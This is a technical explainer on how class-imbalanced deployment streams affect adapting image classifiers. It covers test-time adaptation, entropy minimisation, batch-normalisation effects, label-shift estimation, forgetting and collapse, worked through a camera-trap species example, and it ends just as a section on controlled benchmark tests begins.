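# Class imbalance in deployment streams: how adapting models lose rare classes, and how to test for it

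## Adapting models, skewed streams and forgetting: the basic ideas

A deployment stream is class-imbalanced when a few classes supply most of the inputs the model receives. If the model's parameters are fixed, the imbalance changes little beyond how often each kind of mistake occurs. It matters more if the model keeps updating on those inputs, because the frequent classes then also shape its parameters.

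Suppose a conservation group straps a motion-triggered camera to a tree and runs its pictures through an image classifier, a neural network that assigns each picture to one of ten local species. The group trained the network on a collection with equal numbers of each species. For the first six weeks, almost every picture shows a roe deer or a wild boar. Badgers appear occasionally, and lynxes never do. The pictures, in order of arrival, form the *stream*. Deer and boar are its common classes, or *head classes*, and badgers are a rare class, or *tail class*. The lynx is an *absent class* because it was in the training collection but does not appear in the stream during the period under study. The *class prior* is the share of pictures belonging to each species, which was a tenth each in training and is nearly half each for deer and boar in these six weeks. If only the shares change and each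 species still looks the same, the change is a *label shift*.

Real cameras produce streams much like this one. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents StreamTrap, a benchmark built from 546 camera traps. On average, the two most common species at a site account for about 71 per cent of its pictures. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) defines a natural stream as data that a source generates continuously in real time, and an artificial stream as a stored dataset that is fed to the model in pieces. With an artificial stream, the experimenter can choose the order of the data and therefore how skewed the stream is.

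The pictures also change in appearance as snow falls and the lens gathers dirt, and a network that learned from clear summer pictures makes more mistakes. The group can leave the network unchanged, as a *frozen model*, or let it update in the field. The frozen model is the baseline for judging any kind of updating. The updating method depends on whether anybody supplies the right answers.

### Updating without labels

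*Test-time adaptation* means using unlabelled inputs to update a trained model, or correct its outputs, while it is making predictions. *GoTTA be Diverse* (Alhuwaider, Alsaedy and colleagues, 2026) adds the usual condition that the original training data are unavailable. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) gives practical reasons for working under these limits. A supplier may ship a model without its data for reasons of bandwidth, privacy or profit, and the model has to make predictions before anyone has had time to label the new inputs. The device on the tree holds only the network's parameters and the latest pictures.

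Much of the early work relied on batch normalisation, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced as an aid to training. A network turns each picture into a long list of intermediate numbers, its features, arranged in channels; one channel might respond to antlers, another to stripes. Pictures go through the network in batches. For each channel, a batch normalisation layer computes the mean μ and the variance σ² of the values in the batch and rescales every value x:

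x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε), and then y = γx̂ + β.

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. The network learns the scale γ and the shift β in training. For use after training, Ioffe and Szegedy replaced the batch statistics with fixed averages from the training data, so that the output for a picture depends only on that picture. Test-time adaptation often recomputes μ and σ² from each incoming batch instead. If fog lowers all of a channel's values, subtracting the mean of the foggy batch removes much of the fog's effect. But the prediction for one picture then depends on which other pictures are in its batch.

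TENT, the method of Wang and colleagues, adds a learning step to this. It uses *entropy minimisation*, which means changing the model so that its predictions become more confident. The entropy of a prediction is H = −Σ p_c log p_c, where p_c is the probability the model gives to class c. With natural logarithms, probabilities of 0.6 for deer, 0.3 for boar and 0.1 for badger have an entropy of 0.90. If they change to 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02, the entropy falls to 0.38. Wang and colleagues chose entropy because confident predictions tend to be right more often, so confidence can stand in for the missing labels.

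For each batch, the forward pass computes new means and variances layer by layer and yields the predictions. A backward pass then computes the gradient of the entropy, averaged over the batch, with respect to the scale and shift of every channel, and moves both a small step downhill:

γ ← γ − η ∂H/∂γ and β ← β − η ∂H/∂β,

where η is the learning rate. All other parameters stay fixed; the scales and shifts make up less than 1 per cent of the total. The new values take effect from the next batch.

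H does not depend on the correct species, so the entropy of a hundred predictions is zero whether the network is certain of the right class for every picture or certain that all hundred show deer. Wang and colleagues noted that optimising a single prediction has a trivial solution, which is to give all the probability to the class that is already most probable. They guarded against this by optimising shared parameters over a whole batch, which makes the trivial solution harder to reach but does not rule it out. *Collapse* is the state in which an adapting model assigns nearly every input to one or a few classes.

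Other methods train on *pseudo-labels*, which are the model's own predictions treated as true labels. *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (Amar and Lindenbaum, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which a "teacher" copy of the network labels each batch and a "student" copy learns from those labels. The teacher's parameters are updated as a slow moving average of the student's. A few methods leave the parameters unchanged and correct only the output probabilities. Entropy minimisation and pseudo-labelling both take their training signal from the model's own outputs, so an early bias towards predicting deer can reinforce itself.

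### Updating with labels that arrive later

If a volunteer collects the memory card every month and names the animals, the network can learn from true labels. *Continual learning* is training a model on data that arrive over time, usually with labels and with limited access to old data. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) stresses in its definition that the learning is incremental, meaning that new knowledge should add to the old without overwriting it.

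Labelling animal pictures takes time, and *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (Csaba, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the order of events when labels arrive late. At each step, the stream delivers a new batch and the model predicts its classes. The annotator then returns the labels for the batch that arrived d steps earlier. Finally, the model updates on the labelled data gathered so far, and may also use the newer, unlabelled pictures. With weekly steps and d = 4, the model that sorts this week's pictures has learned from no labelled picture less than four weeks old. If the badgers moved in two weeks ago, its labelled training data does not yet include any pictures taken since then.

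Training a model only on the newest data harms its performance on older data, because the model uses the same parameters for both. Each update moves the parameters towards values that lower the loss, a measure of error, on the new pictures, and usually away from values that suited the earlier ones. When the model loses its earlier ability quickly and drastically, researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. Van de Ven and colleagues explain that the same network can learn both sets of data if training interleaves them, so a shortage of capacity is not the cause.

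*Replay* approximates that interleaving. The system keeps a *replay buffer*, a small store of past examples, and mixes some of them into every later update, so that training minimises

ℓ_total = ℓ_current + ℓ_replay,

often with a weight on one of the terms. Suppose that the buffer holds 20 pictures of each of the ten species and that each update draws 32 of them at random. About three will be lynxes, though no lynx has passed the camera for weeks.

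If the buffer keeps the latest 200 pictures, or a random 200 of all the pictures so far, it will contain deer and boar and hardly anything else, so replay will repeat the skew of the stream. Reserving a quota of places for each species avoids this, provided that somebody knows which species each picture shows. Test-time adaptation uses buffers too, but there, as Alhuwaider and colleagues describe, the quotas have to go by pseudo-label, so a badger that the network mistakes for a boar takes up one of the places reserved for boar.

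Jeon and colleagues point out that ecologists archive their labelled camera pictures and can train on all of them again, whereas continual-learning research generally assumes that most old data are gone. Full access to the archive removes the need for a small buffer, but the archive is still imbalanced.

### Runs, rarity and absence

People call a stream skewed under three conditions, and a remedy for one may not help with another. We use p(y) for the class shares over the whole stream and p(y | t) for the shares around time t. Our example is a stream of 900 pictures of deer, boar and badgers.

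A stream that is balanced overall can still deliver its classes in *runs*, such as 300 deer, then 300 boar, then 300 badgers. In this example p(y) is one third for each species, but at any time t, p(y | t) puts nearly all the probability on one of them. *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios* (2023) uses this gap to explain why learning from consecutive inputs can mislead a model. Runs are common wherever a sensor takes readings faster than its surroundings change. *NOTE* (Gong, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car, which meets mostly other cars on a highway and many more pedestrians and bicycles downtown.

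A run disturbs batch normalisation directly. If m_c is a channel's average value for species c, and π_c is that species' share of the batch, then the batch mean is μ = Σ π_c m_c. Recomputing μ is meant to correct for changes in the m_c, such as those caused by fog. A run of deer changes the π_c, but the layer still subtracts the resulting mean. For example, a channel that responds to antlers might have the value 6 for deer and 2 for other animals. In a batch with half of each, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 2, so normalisation gives deer +1 and the others −1. If a batch contains only deer, half with the value 5 and half with 7, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 1. The deer with the value 5 then get −1, the same value that other animals got in the mixed batch. Gong and colleagues describe the effect as removing the content of the inputs along with their style. Averaging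 the statistics over many batches helps because they then cover more species, and *Unraveling Batch Normalization for Realistic Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) proposes a moving average for this reason.

*Rarity* is a skew in p(y) itself. Suppose the 900 pictures are 440 deer, 440 boar and 20 badgers, scattered evenly. A longer memory doesn't help on its own here, because the whole stream is as skewed as any part of it. But a method that recognises the 20 badgers can give them extra weight or keep them in a buffer.

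With *absence*, the stream contains 450 deer, 450 boar and no badgers, so no reweighting or resampling of the stream can produce one. The only remaining information about badgers is in the parameters the network started with, unless somebody kept the old training pictures. An absent class is different from an unknown one, because the network has an output for badgers and could still use it correctly, but it has no correct output for an animal outside its ten species.

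The same stream can fall under different headings depending on the period considered. Badgers that are absent in February may appear many times in a row in April. Experimental streams can also fit more than one heading. In the "fixed-skew" streams of Amar and Lindenbaum, the strength of the imbalance stays constant but the head classes change from segment to segment, so a class that is rare in one segment may be frequent in the next. In class-incremental learning, by contrast, a popular continual-learning set-up, each class appears in one block of training data and never again. Cossu, Graffieti and colleagues (2021), in *Is Class-Incremental Enough for Continual Learning?*, object that classes do recur in many real environments, and that a design without any repetition exaggerates forgetting.

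### Two things called forgetting

*Forgetting* is a drop in a model's accuracy on a class after updates on other data. *Stream accuracy* is the share of the stream's inputs that the model classifies correctly, so frequent classes count most. *Class-balanced accuracy* is the mean of the per-class accuracies, so every class counts equally.

A fall in accuracy on lynxes can have two different causes. One is that the network predicts "lynx" less readily because lynxes have become rare. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a picture shows a lynx rather than a boar are the ratio of the picture's likelihood under each species, multiplied by the ratio of their priors. Suppose a lynx is four times as likely as a boar to produce a particular blurred shape at dusk. With equal priors, the odds are 4 to 1, so the probability of lynx is 80 per cent and the answer is lynx. If there is one lynx for every 99 boar,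 the odds are 4 to 99, so the probability of lynx falls to about 4 per cent and the answer is boar. The factor of four, which expresses what the network has learned about how the two animals look, is the same in both calculations.

This kind of change is easy to undo. A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Adding a constant to one logit multiplies the odds of that class, so adding log 99, or about 4.6, to the lynx's logit multiplies its odds by 99 and restores the original answer. In *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) study this correction for networks whose further training omitted some classes. They add the same number to the logit of every omitted class and leave the rest of the network unchanged. They ask whether the old ability is "forgotten" for good or only "buried" under scores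 that favour the classes in the newer data.

The other cause is that the network can no longer tell a lynx from other animals at all. Its features for lynxes and for boar have moved together or spread out until they overlap. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, measure the separation of two classes as

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² / Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂),

the squared distance between their average feature vectors divided by the total spread around those averages. When this ratio is close to zero, the two averages all but coincide relative to the spread, and raising the lynx's logit mostly turns boar into false lynxes.

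Lanzillotta and colleagues use a linear probe to find out which of the two has happened. They freeze the features, train a new linear classifier on them with labelled examples of the old classes, and compare its accuracy with that of the network's own output. Suppose the network now recognises 10 per cent of lynxes and a probe recognises 88 per cent. The features still separate lynxes from other species, so the loss is what they call shallow forgetting. If the probe's accuracy has instead fallen from 90 to 40 per cent, much of the loss is deep forgetting. Shallow forgetting covers any fault in the output that a linear probe could repair, including a tilted boundary between two species that no single constant could correct. TENT's updates can in principle cause either kind, because they adjust scales and shifts throughout the network and so alter the features as well as the final scores.

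Deep forgetting is much harder to reverse than shallow forgetting. The group may be able to fix a shallow loss by adjusting one number per class, or at most by fitting a new final layer to some labelled pictures. If the features no longer separate lynxes from boar, the group has to train the network again on pictures of lynxes, which the stream has not provided. Otherwise it can go back to a saved copy of the frozen model and lose whatever the updates had gained on snow, fog and a dirty lens.

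## What theory says a skewed stream does to an adapting model

### The ideal response to a change of prior

Under a pure label shift, the best response leaves the network's parameters alone. Let p_train(c | x) be the probability that the trained network gives to class c for picture x. Let p_train(c) be the share of that class in the training data and p_new(c) its share in the stream. By Bayes' rule, the right probability for the stream is

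p_new(c | x) = p(x | c) · p_new(c) / p_new(x).

The likelihood p(x | c) needs no subscript, because it is the same in both settings. Bayes' rule applied to the training data gives p(x | c) = p_train(c | x) · p_train(x) / p_train(c). Substituting this into the first equation yields

p_new(c | x) ∝ p_train(c | x) · p_new(c) / p_train(c).

The leftover factor, p_train(x) / p_new(x), is the same for every class, so it cancels when the results are rescaled to sum to one. In *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) concluded that a label shift in principle requires only reweighting the outputs.

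Suppose a network trained on equal numbers of lynxes and boar gives a picture a 0.7 probability of lynx, and lynxes then fall to 1 per cent of the stream. Adjusting for the new prior changes the lynx's score to 0.7 × 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.014 and the boar's to 0.3 × 0.99 / 0.5 = 0.594, which rescale to a lynx probability of about 0.023. With this prior, the classifier predicts lynx only when the original probability exceeds 0.99, so it will miss many lynxes. The new prior is still right for stream accuracy, because about 98 of every 100 pictures with an original lynx probability of 0.7 now show boar. The equal prior remains right for class-balanced accuracy, whatever the stream contains.

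Restoring the prior undoes the change. If lynxes again make up half of the pictures, setting p_new back to 0.5 returns the probability to exactly 0.7, because the network itself never changed. A prior of exactly zero turns every lynx probability into zero, and the 0.7 can then be recovered only from the uncorrected output, which the frozen network still computes.

A frozen model can also lose only a limited amount of accuracy under a pure label shift. Its per-class accuracies stay fixed as long as the classes keep their appearance, and its stream accuracy is the average of these, weighted by the class shares. Its stream accuracy therefore cannot fall below its accuracy on its worst class, as Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) point out in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*. A model that recognises 95 per cent of deer, 90 per cent of boar and 70 per cent of badgers will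 score at least 70 per cent on any mixture of the three. An adapting model has no such guarantee, because its per-class accuracies can change.

### Estimating the prior without labels

The formula needs p_new(c), and nobody has labelled the stream. Counting the network's predictions is not enough, because mistakes on a common class inflate the count of a rare one. Suppose a network recognises 90 per cent of deer and 90 per cent of badgers, confuses each only with the other, and labels 14 per cent of the stream as badgers. If q is the true share of badgers, then

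0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.14,

so q is 0.05. About two thirds of the supposed badgers are deer.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extended this calculation to any number of classes. They use labelled data from the training distribution to measure a confusion matrix, which records how often the network predicts each class for each true class. The predicted shares in the stream equal this matrix multiplied by the true shares, so inverting the matrix recovers the true shares. This works even if the network is biased or inaccurate, as long as the matrix has an inverse and every class in the stream was also in the training data. The matrix has no inverse if the network cannot tell two species apart at all.

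The other main approach is expectation-maximisation, which Saerens and colleagues applied to this problem in 2002. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) describes the procedure, which uses the training prior as its first estimate. The expectation step corrects every picture's probabilities with the formula above, using the current estimate of the prior. The maximisation step averages the corrected probabilities to get the next estimate, and the two steps alternate until the estimate settles. Suppose the network in the deer and badger example gives a badger probability of 0.9 to the 14 per cent of pictures it labels as badgers and 0.1 to the rest. If the training priors are equal, the next three estimates of the badger share are 21, 12 and 9 per cent, and the estimate eventually settles at 5 per cent.

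Expectation-maximisation relies on *calibration*, meaning that the network's probabilities match how often it is right. If the same network made the same decisions but with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the estimate would settle at 13 per cent instead of 5. In *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) proved that the method converges to the true prior if the network is fully calibrated and its confusion matrix has an inverse. In their two-class example, the error is proportional to both the miscalibration and the size of the shift, so a poorly calibrated network does worst on the most skewed streams. With good calibration, expectation-maximisation had between a tenth and a half of the mean squared error of the confusion-matrix method in their experiments. They attribute the difference to information the confusion matrix discards, since it usually records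 only which class the network ranked first.

Estimates for rare classes are noisy under either approach. Suppose badgers are really 1 per cent of the stream and the network again recognises 90 per cent of each species. It will label about 97 of 900 pictures as badgers, and only about 8 of those labels will be correct. The count of 97 will typically vary by about 9 in either direction by chance. After the inversion, the estimated share has an uncertainty of 1.3 percentage points, which is larger than the share itself, so roughly one sample in five gives a negative estimate. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022) note in *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* that an unbiased estimator has to be able to go negative. Clipping a negative estimate to zero would rule out badgers altogether.

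Lipton and colleagues give a general bound. With n labelled pictures, m pictures from the stream and k classes, the squared error in the ratios w_c = p_new(c) / p_train(c) is, up to a constant factor, at most

(1 / σ_min²) · (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m).

σ_min measures how far the matrix of joint frequencies is from having no inverse. For a perfect classifier, it equals the rarest class's share of the training data. With ten equally common classes, 1/σ_min² is 100, but it rises to a million if the rarest class supplies a thousandth of the training data. These figures come from an upper bound on the error, so real errors can be far smaller. But a better classifier does not remove the problem, because the method still has to divide by the rarest class's small training share.

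A perfect classifier would also struggle to tell whether a class is rare or absent. If 900 independent pictures contain no badger, the true share of badgers could still be as high as 0.33 per cent, because at that share there is about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none. So the data do not justify setting the prior for badgers to zero.

Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, add a prior belief about the class shares to expectation-maximisation. This works like adding α_c − 1 imaginary pictures of each class c to the count, so if α_c is above 1, the class's estimated share cannot reach zero. They fit the α values along with the shares. Their online version updates the estimate as each picture arrives, and their analysis shows that faster convergence makes the estimate less precise.

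Zhang and colleagues' method needs only the top-ranked class to be right after reweighting. It counts the classes among the network's most confident predictions, then works through the remaining images from most to least confident. It corrects each prediction using the class shares counted so far and adds the result to the count. On two standard sets of small images, it estimated the shares more accurately than expectation-maximisation. But as the update formula is written, a class with no confident predictions starts with a share of zero and stays there, because the correction multiplies by that share, which is a serious weakness if the rare class is important.

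### Tracking a prior that keeps moving

In wildlife monitoring, the species mix changes with place and season, and labels are hard to collect in time. Bai and colleagues give this as an example of *online* label shift. Theorists judge methods for this problem by their *regret*, the extra error a method makes compared with a reference strategy that has the benefit of hindsight.

Wu and colleagues compared their method with the best single set of class weights for the whole stream. They showed that a single unlabelled picture gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of a classifier's expected error. This let them use ordinary gradient descent on the class weights, and the average regret relative to the best fixed weights shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T steps. The proof assumes that the error is a convex function of the weights, which they found to be approximately true. The comparison is undemanding.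 If deer fill the first half of a stream and boar the second, the best fixed weights may be close to equal, so a method could have no regret while doing no better than the frozen model.

Bai and colleagues instead used *dynamic regret*, which compares the method with the best model at each moment. No method can keep this low if the shares jump about arbitrarily, so their bound depends on the total movement of the prior,

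V_T = Σ_t Σ_c |p_t(c) − p_{t−1}(c)|,

where p_t(c) is the share of class c at time t. The total regret grows as V_T^{1/3} T^{2/3}, and no algorithm can improve on that rate in the worst case. Dividing by T gives an average regret of (V_T / T)^{1/3}, leaving out constants. A complete switch from deer to boar adds 2 to V_T. With one such switch in 10,000 pictures the expression is about 0.06, and with a switch every hundred pictures it is about 0.27. A second algorithm reuses past information, and has a lower bound when the changes follow a pattern such as the seasons.

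Baby, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Online Label Shift*, reached the same rate without assuming convexity. They keep the original classifier and reweight its outputs using an estimate of the current prior. They use the confusion matrix to estimate the prior from each new picture. These estimates are right on average but far too noisy to use directly, so the algorithm averages them over stretches of the stream in which the class shares change little. Averaging over a longer stretch reduces the noise but delays the response to changes. In their experiments, the method often improved accuracy by 1 to 3 per cent over the alternatives.

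These guarantees offer little protection to rare classes. Wu and colleagues write the expected error as

Σ_c p_new(c) · (1 − accuracy on c).

A species with a share of one in a thousand adds at most 0.001 to this sum, even if the classifier never recognises it, and an absent species adds nothing. A classifier can therefore have near-zero regret and still miss every lynx. The form of the adaptation, rather than low regret, protects the lynx. In the methods of Wu and colleagues and of Baby and colleagues, only the class weights change. Bai and colleagues update a model's parameters, but they train on stored, labelled examples of every class, weighted by the estimated prior, and they use the original classifier for the estimate. All three methods need the confusion matrix from before deployment to remain valid, so the network whose predictions they use to estimate the prior must stay unchanged.

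### What a skewed batch does to features and boundaries

TENT and its relatives change the network itself, and they do so without estimating a prior. The first distortion comes from batch statistics, before any gradient step. A channel's variance over a batch has two parts,

σ² = Σ π_c s_c² + Σ π_c (m_c − μ)²,

where π_c is the share of species c in the batch, m_c its average value and s_c² the variance within the species. The second part is the spread between species, and it almost vanishes when one species fills the batch. Dividing by the smaller σ then magnifies differences between one deer and another.

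In the antler example, normalising an evenly mixed batch turned the values 6 for deer and 2 for other animals into +1 and −1. Now take a batch of 99 deer, whose values have a standard deviation of 1, and a single badger. The batch mean is 5.96 and the standard deviation is about 1.07, so a typical deer gets a value near 0 and the badger gets −3.7. The later layers were trained with deer near +1 and other animals near −1, so deer now fall at the midpoint of the usual range and the badger falls far outside it. If the normalisation layer computes its statistics afresh for each batch, this distortion ends with the next mixed batch.

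The gradient step leaves a lasting change. Write z_c for the logit of class c and z̄ = Σ p_c z_c for the average logit, weighted by the predicted probabilities. The derivative of the entropy is

∂H/∂z_c = p_c (z̄ − z_c).

The derivative of the entropy with respect to a class's logit is negative when that logit is above the probability-weighted average, so a gradient descent step on the entropy raises it. If the model gives deer a probability of 0.6, boar 0.3 and badger 0.1, the derivatives are −0.23, +0.09 and +0.14. The step therefore raises the deer logit and lowers the other two.

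*CAMA* (2026) proves that such a step on the logits always widens the lead of the top-ranked class. It follows that, if every picture in a batch has the same top class, the average probability of that class is at least exp(−H), where H is the average entropy. This average is at least 0.41 when H is 0.90 and at least 0.90 when H is 0.10, and as H approaches zero the batch collapses onto the class. If the batch contains only deer, these predictions are correct, but the step changes parameters that the network will also use for other animals.

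*Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* (Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two clusters of points, one red and one green, and a boundary between them. The first two batches contain only red points. Entropy minimisation makes the model more confident about these points by pushing the boundary further away from them. By the time green points arrive in the third batch, the boundary has moved past the green cluster, so the model classifies all of it as red.

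A one-dimensional example shows how this happens. Suppose deer are at x = 2, badgers are at x = −2, and the model's logit for deer relative to badger is s = x + b. With b = 0, the boundary is at zero and the model gives a deer a probability of 0.88 of being a deer. Every batch of deer raises b. At b = 2.5, that probability is 0.99, but the boundary has moved to −2.5, so the model misclassifies a badger as a deer, with a probability of 0.62. The gradient with respect to b is −s·p(1 − p), where p is the probability of deer, so for a deer its size falls from 0.21 at b = 0 to 0.05 at b = 2.5. The drift slows as the model becomes confident, but nothing in a stream of deer lowers b again.

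*CLIPTTA* (2025) compares entropy minimisation with a contrastive loss, which takes account of the other pictures in the batch. As one class takes over the batch, the gradient of the contrastive loss vanishes, while entropy minimisation continues to reinforce the dominant class. Entropy falls whether adaptation is helping or not, so telling the difference requires labels.

### How the shift parameter comes to favour the dominant class

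TENT does not update the final layer, so the decision boundary stays fixed in feature space while the features move across it. Weerasinghe, Tennakoon and colleagues (2026) derive what causes this movement in *Logit-Adjusted Test-Time Adaptation under Partial Class Imbalance*. They take one batch normalisation layer, with output h = γx̂ + β, and write all the layers between it and the final layer as a function ψ. The final layer receives u = ψ(h) and computes the logits z = Wu + b. The row of W for class c is that class's weight vector, ω_c. They track the shift parameter, β.

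The derivation starts with the chain rule. Changing β by some amount changes h by the same amount, so

∂H/∂β = Jᵀ · ∂H/∂u,

where J is the *Jacobian* of ψ, the matrix of derivatives that tells how each component of u responds to each component of h. The superscript T marks the transpose. Next, the entropy gradient from above passes back through the final layer:

∂H/∂u = Σ_c p_c (z̄ − z_c) ω_c.

Now let one class dominate, say deer, with a probability close to 1 for almost every picture. Weerasinghe and colleagues keep only the deer term, which leaves υω_deer. The factor υ is the sum of p_deer(z̄ − z_deer) over the batch, and it is negative because the deer logit is above the average. The update of the shift parameter becomes

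β ← β − ηυv, with v = Jᵀω_deer.

Since υ is negative, every step adds a positive multiple of v to β. If v and υ stay constant, β equals β₀ − Tηυv after T steps. The second term grows with T while β₀ stays fixed, so the direction of β converges to that of v, which is the direction that raises the deer score. For example, if β₀ is (0, 1) and each step adds (0.01, 0), the cosine of the angle between β and v is 0.71 after 100 steps and 0.995 after 1,000.

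The last stage converts this drift into logits. To a first approximation, each update changes them by −ηυWJJᵀω_deer. For deer, the change is

Δz_deer = −ηυ‖Jᵀω_deer‖²,

which is positive because it contains a squared length. For another class k, it is −ηυ⟨Jᵀω_k, Jᵀω_deer⟩, where the angle brackets denote the inner product. This bias applies to any picture that passes through the layer, including one of a lynx. If each step raises the deer logit by 0.01 more than the lynx logit, then a lynx that began with a lead of 3 becomes a deer after 300 steps. When several head classes share the stream, β drifts towards a weighted combination of their directions.

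*Balanced Prompt Adaptation against Entropy-Induced Collapse for Test-Time Binary Segmentation* (2026) finds a related effect within single images, where the task is to label each pixel as object or background. When one class is in the majority, entropy minimisation can strengthen that class through a drift that both classes share.

Weerasinghe and colleagues make several simplifications in their derivation. One of them, dropping the terms for the other classes, is a substantial approximation. The coefficients p_c(z̄ − z_c) always add up to zero, as in the example with −0.23, 0.09 and 0.14, so the sum of the dropped coefficients is equal in magnitude to the one that remains. Keeping these terms replaces ω_deer with the difference between ω_deer and a weighted average of the other weight vectors. The deer logit still rises relative to the same weighted average of the other logits, so the main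 conclusion holds in relative terms.

Treating υ as constant is also unrealistic, because the gradient shrinks as the predictions become confident. The drift is therefore slower than the formula suggests, but in the same direction. The claim that the deer logit gains the most also assumes that the vectors Jᵀω_k have similar lengths. A class with a much longer vector in nearly the same direction could gain more.

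The most important assumption is the *frozen Jacobian*, which means that J stays the same throughout the drift. In a real network, J depends on the features, since many units respond to some pictures and not to others, and it changes as the layers above are updated. Weerasinghe and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that if J varies smoothly, β follows a moving target and lines up with it only approximately. If J changes a lot, successive steps may point in different directions and partly cancel.

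The squared length appears only because the same J describes both the deer image that caused the update and the image that the update affects. An absent class, such as lynx, may have a different Jacobian. The change in a lynx image's deer logit is then proportional to ⟨J_lynxᵀω_deer, J_deerᵀω_deer⟩, which can be small or even negative. So the theory predicts the bias most firmly for animals that the network processes much as it processes deer. In a small test with handwritten digits, where only one digit appeared in the stream, Weerasinghe and colleagues did see the features of missing digits drift towards those of the digit that was present. Their remedy, derived from this analysis, adjusts the logits by adding an estimate of the class prior before computing the entropy.

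Knowing that the Jacobian is constant is not enough to tell whether a model will collapse when both classes are present. *RDumb* (2023) examines a batch normalisation layer followed by logistic regression on two clouds of points, so the part downstream of the normalisation is linear. After the data were rotated slightly and some noise was added, entropy minimisation could raise accuracy at first and then make the model collapse. With other arrangements of the points, it found a good solution and stayed there. The parameters grew noticeably large only after the collapse, so limiting their size would not have prevented it.

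### Collapse without skewed labels

Adapting models also collapse on streams whose true classes are balanced. In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) trace this to a change in the features before adaptation begins. During training, the network learns to group the features of each class into a cluster, with a decision boundary between clusters. A new scanner, a different stain or fog moves the clusters, but the boundary stays fixed. If one cluster partly crosses the boundary and merges with its neighbour, the network predicts the neighbouring class too often. Nielen and colleagues call this skew *prediction bias*.

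They tested the idea on two datasets. Camelyon contains breast-tissue images from five hospitals, and the task is to tell tumour from normal tissue. ImageNet-C adds artificial corruptions such as fog to photographs from 1,000 classes. The table gives the true share of one class in each test and the share the network predicted before and after entropy minimisation.

| Test | Class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
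|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon, trained on hospital 2, used at hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Camelyon, trained on hospital 2, used at hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet-C, heavy fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

At hospital 4, the bias was mild and adaptation reduced it. At hospital 5, the model must have misclassified at least 70 per cent of the tumour images before adapting, and adaptation made it misclassify the rest. Nielen and colleagues suggest that fog makes many photographs look like geysers. Their networks for these tests used group normalisation, which computes its statistics separately for each image, so having too few classes in a batch cannot explain the collapse.

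Adaptation amplifies the skew because images with similar features receive similar gradients, and each gradient makes the current prediction more confident. Tumour images misclassified as normal therefore move further from the decision boundary, along with the normal images they resemble. Images near the boundary then shift toward the normal class too, so the next update starts from more skewed predictions.

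To test whether skewed predictions drive the collapse, Nielen and colleagues divided each picture's entropy by the recent share of its predicted class, so that every predicted class contributed equally to the update. Averaged over all pairs of Camelyon hospitals, class-balanced accuracy was 96.5 per cent with this change, 87.9 per cent with TENT and 87.4 per cent for the frozen model. This is good evidence that the skew matters, but it doesn't show that merged clusters are the only cause of collapse, because a stream of deer pictures produces skewed predictions even if every prediction is correct.

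If 85 per cent of an adapting model's predictions are "normal", it cannot easily distinguish a hospital with few tumours from a network that misses most of them. The methods for estimating a prior have the same problem. Using a confusion matrix that was accurate at the old hospital, they would attribute the missing tumours to a change of prior and make the network even less likely to predict "tumour". Nielen and colleagues' correction errs in the opposite direction because it treats the classes as equally common. They say their estimate of the class shares may deteriorate under skewed label shifts. On ImageNet-C, their default setting scored 48.8 per cent on the standard stream and 38.2 per cent on one where the classes arrived in runs.

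### What happens when the rare class returns

A mistaken prior and a mistaken parameter update can cause the same wrong answer, but they respond differently when the missing class returns. Suppose lynxes reappear after months in which a system saw only boar. If the system corrected its outputs with an estimated prior, the frozen network still gives each lynx picture its original probability, such as 0.7. As more lynx pictures arrive, the average probability of lynx rises, which raises the estimated prior and weakens the correction. The system returns to its original answers without labels, provided the estimated prior never reached zero.

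With entropy minimisation, the altered network may already rank boar first for the lynx pictures. Lowering the entropy then raises the boar logit further, so the error can grow when the lynxes return. If the drift had only added a constant to each logit, subtracting those constants would repair it, but finding them would require labelled lynx pictures.

A shift inside the network can do more damage. Many networks pass each channel through a unit that replaces negative values with zero. Suppose a channel has the value 0.5 for lynxes and 1.5 for boar, and the shift parameter drifts down by 2. Both values are now negative, so the unit outputs zero for both, and later layers can no longer use this channel to tell the animals apart. The gradient through the unit is also zero, so these pictures can no longer move the parameter back.

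Boudiaf and colleagues avoid this risk by keeping the classifier frozen and correcting only its output probabilities, one batch at a time. Their method can still get a batch wrong, but earlier batches of boar don't affect its predictions for a later batch of lynx.

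## Controlled tests without labels: streams dominated by a few classes

Most controlled tests of skewed streams use three sets of corrupted photographs. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C contain small images from 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet-C contains larger images from 1,000. Each set applies 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur and snow, at five levels of severity. The results below are for the most severe level unless stated otherwise.

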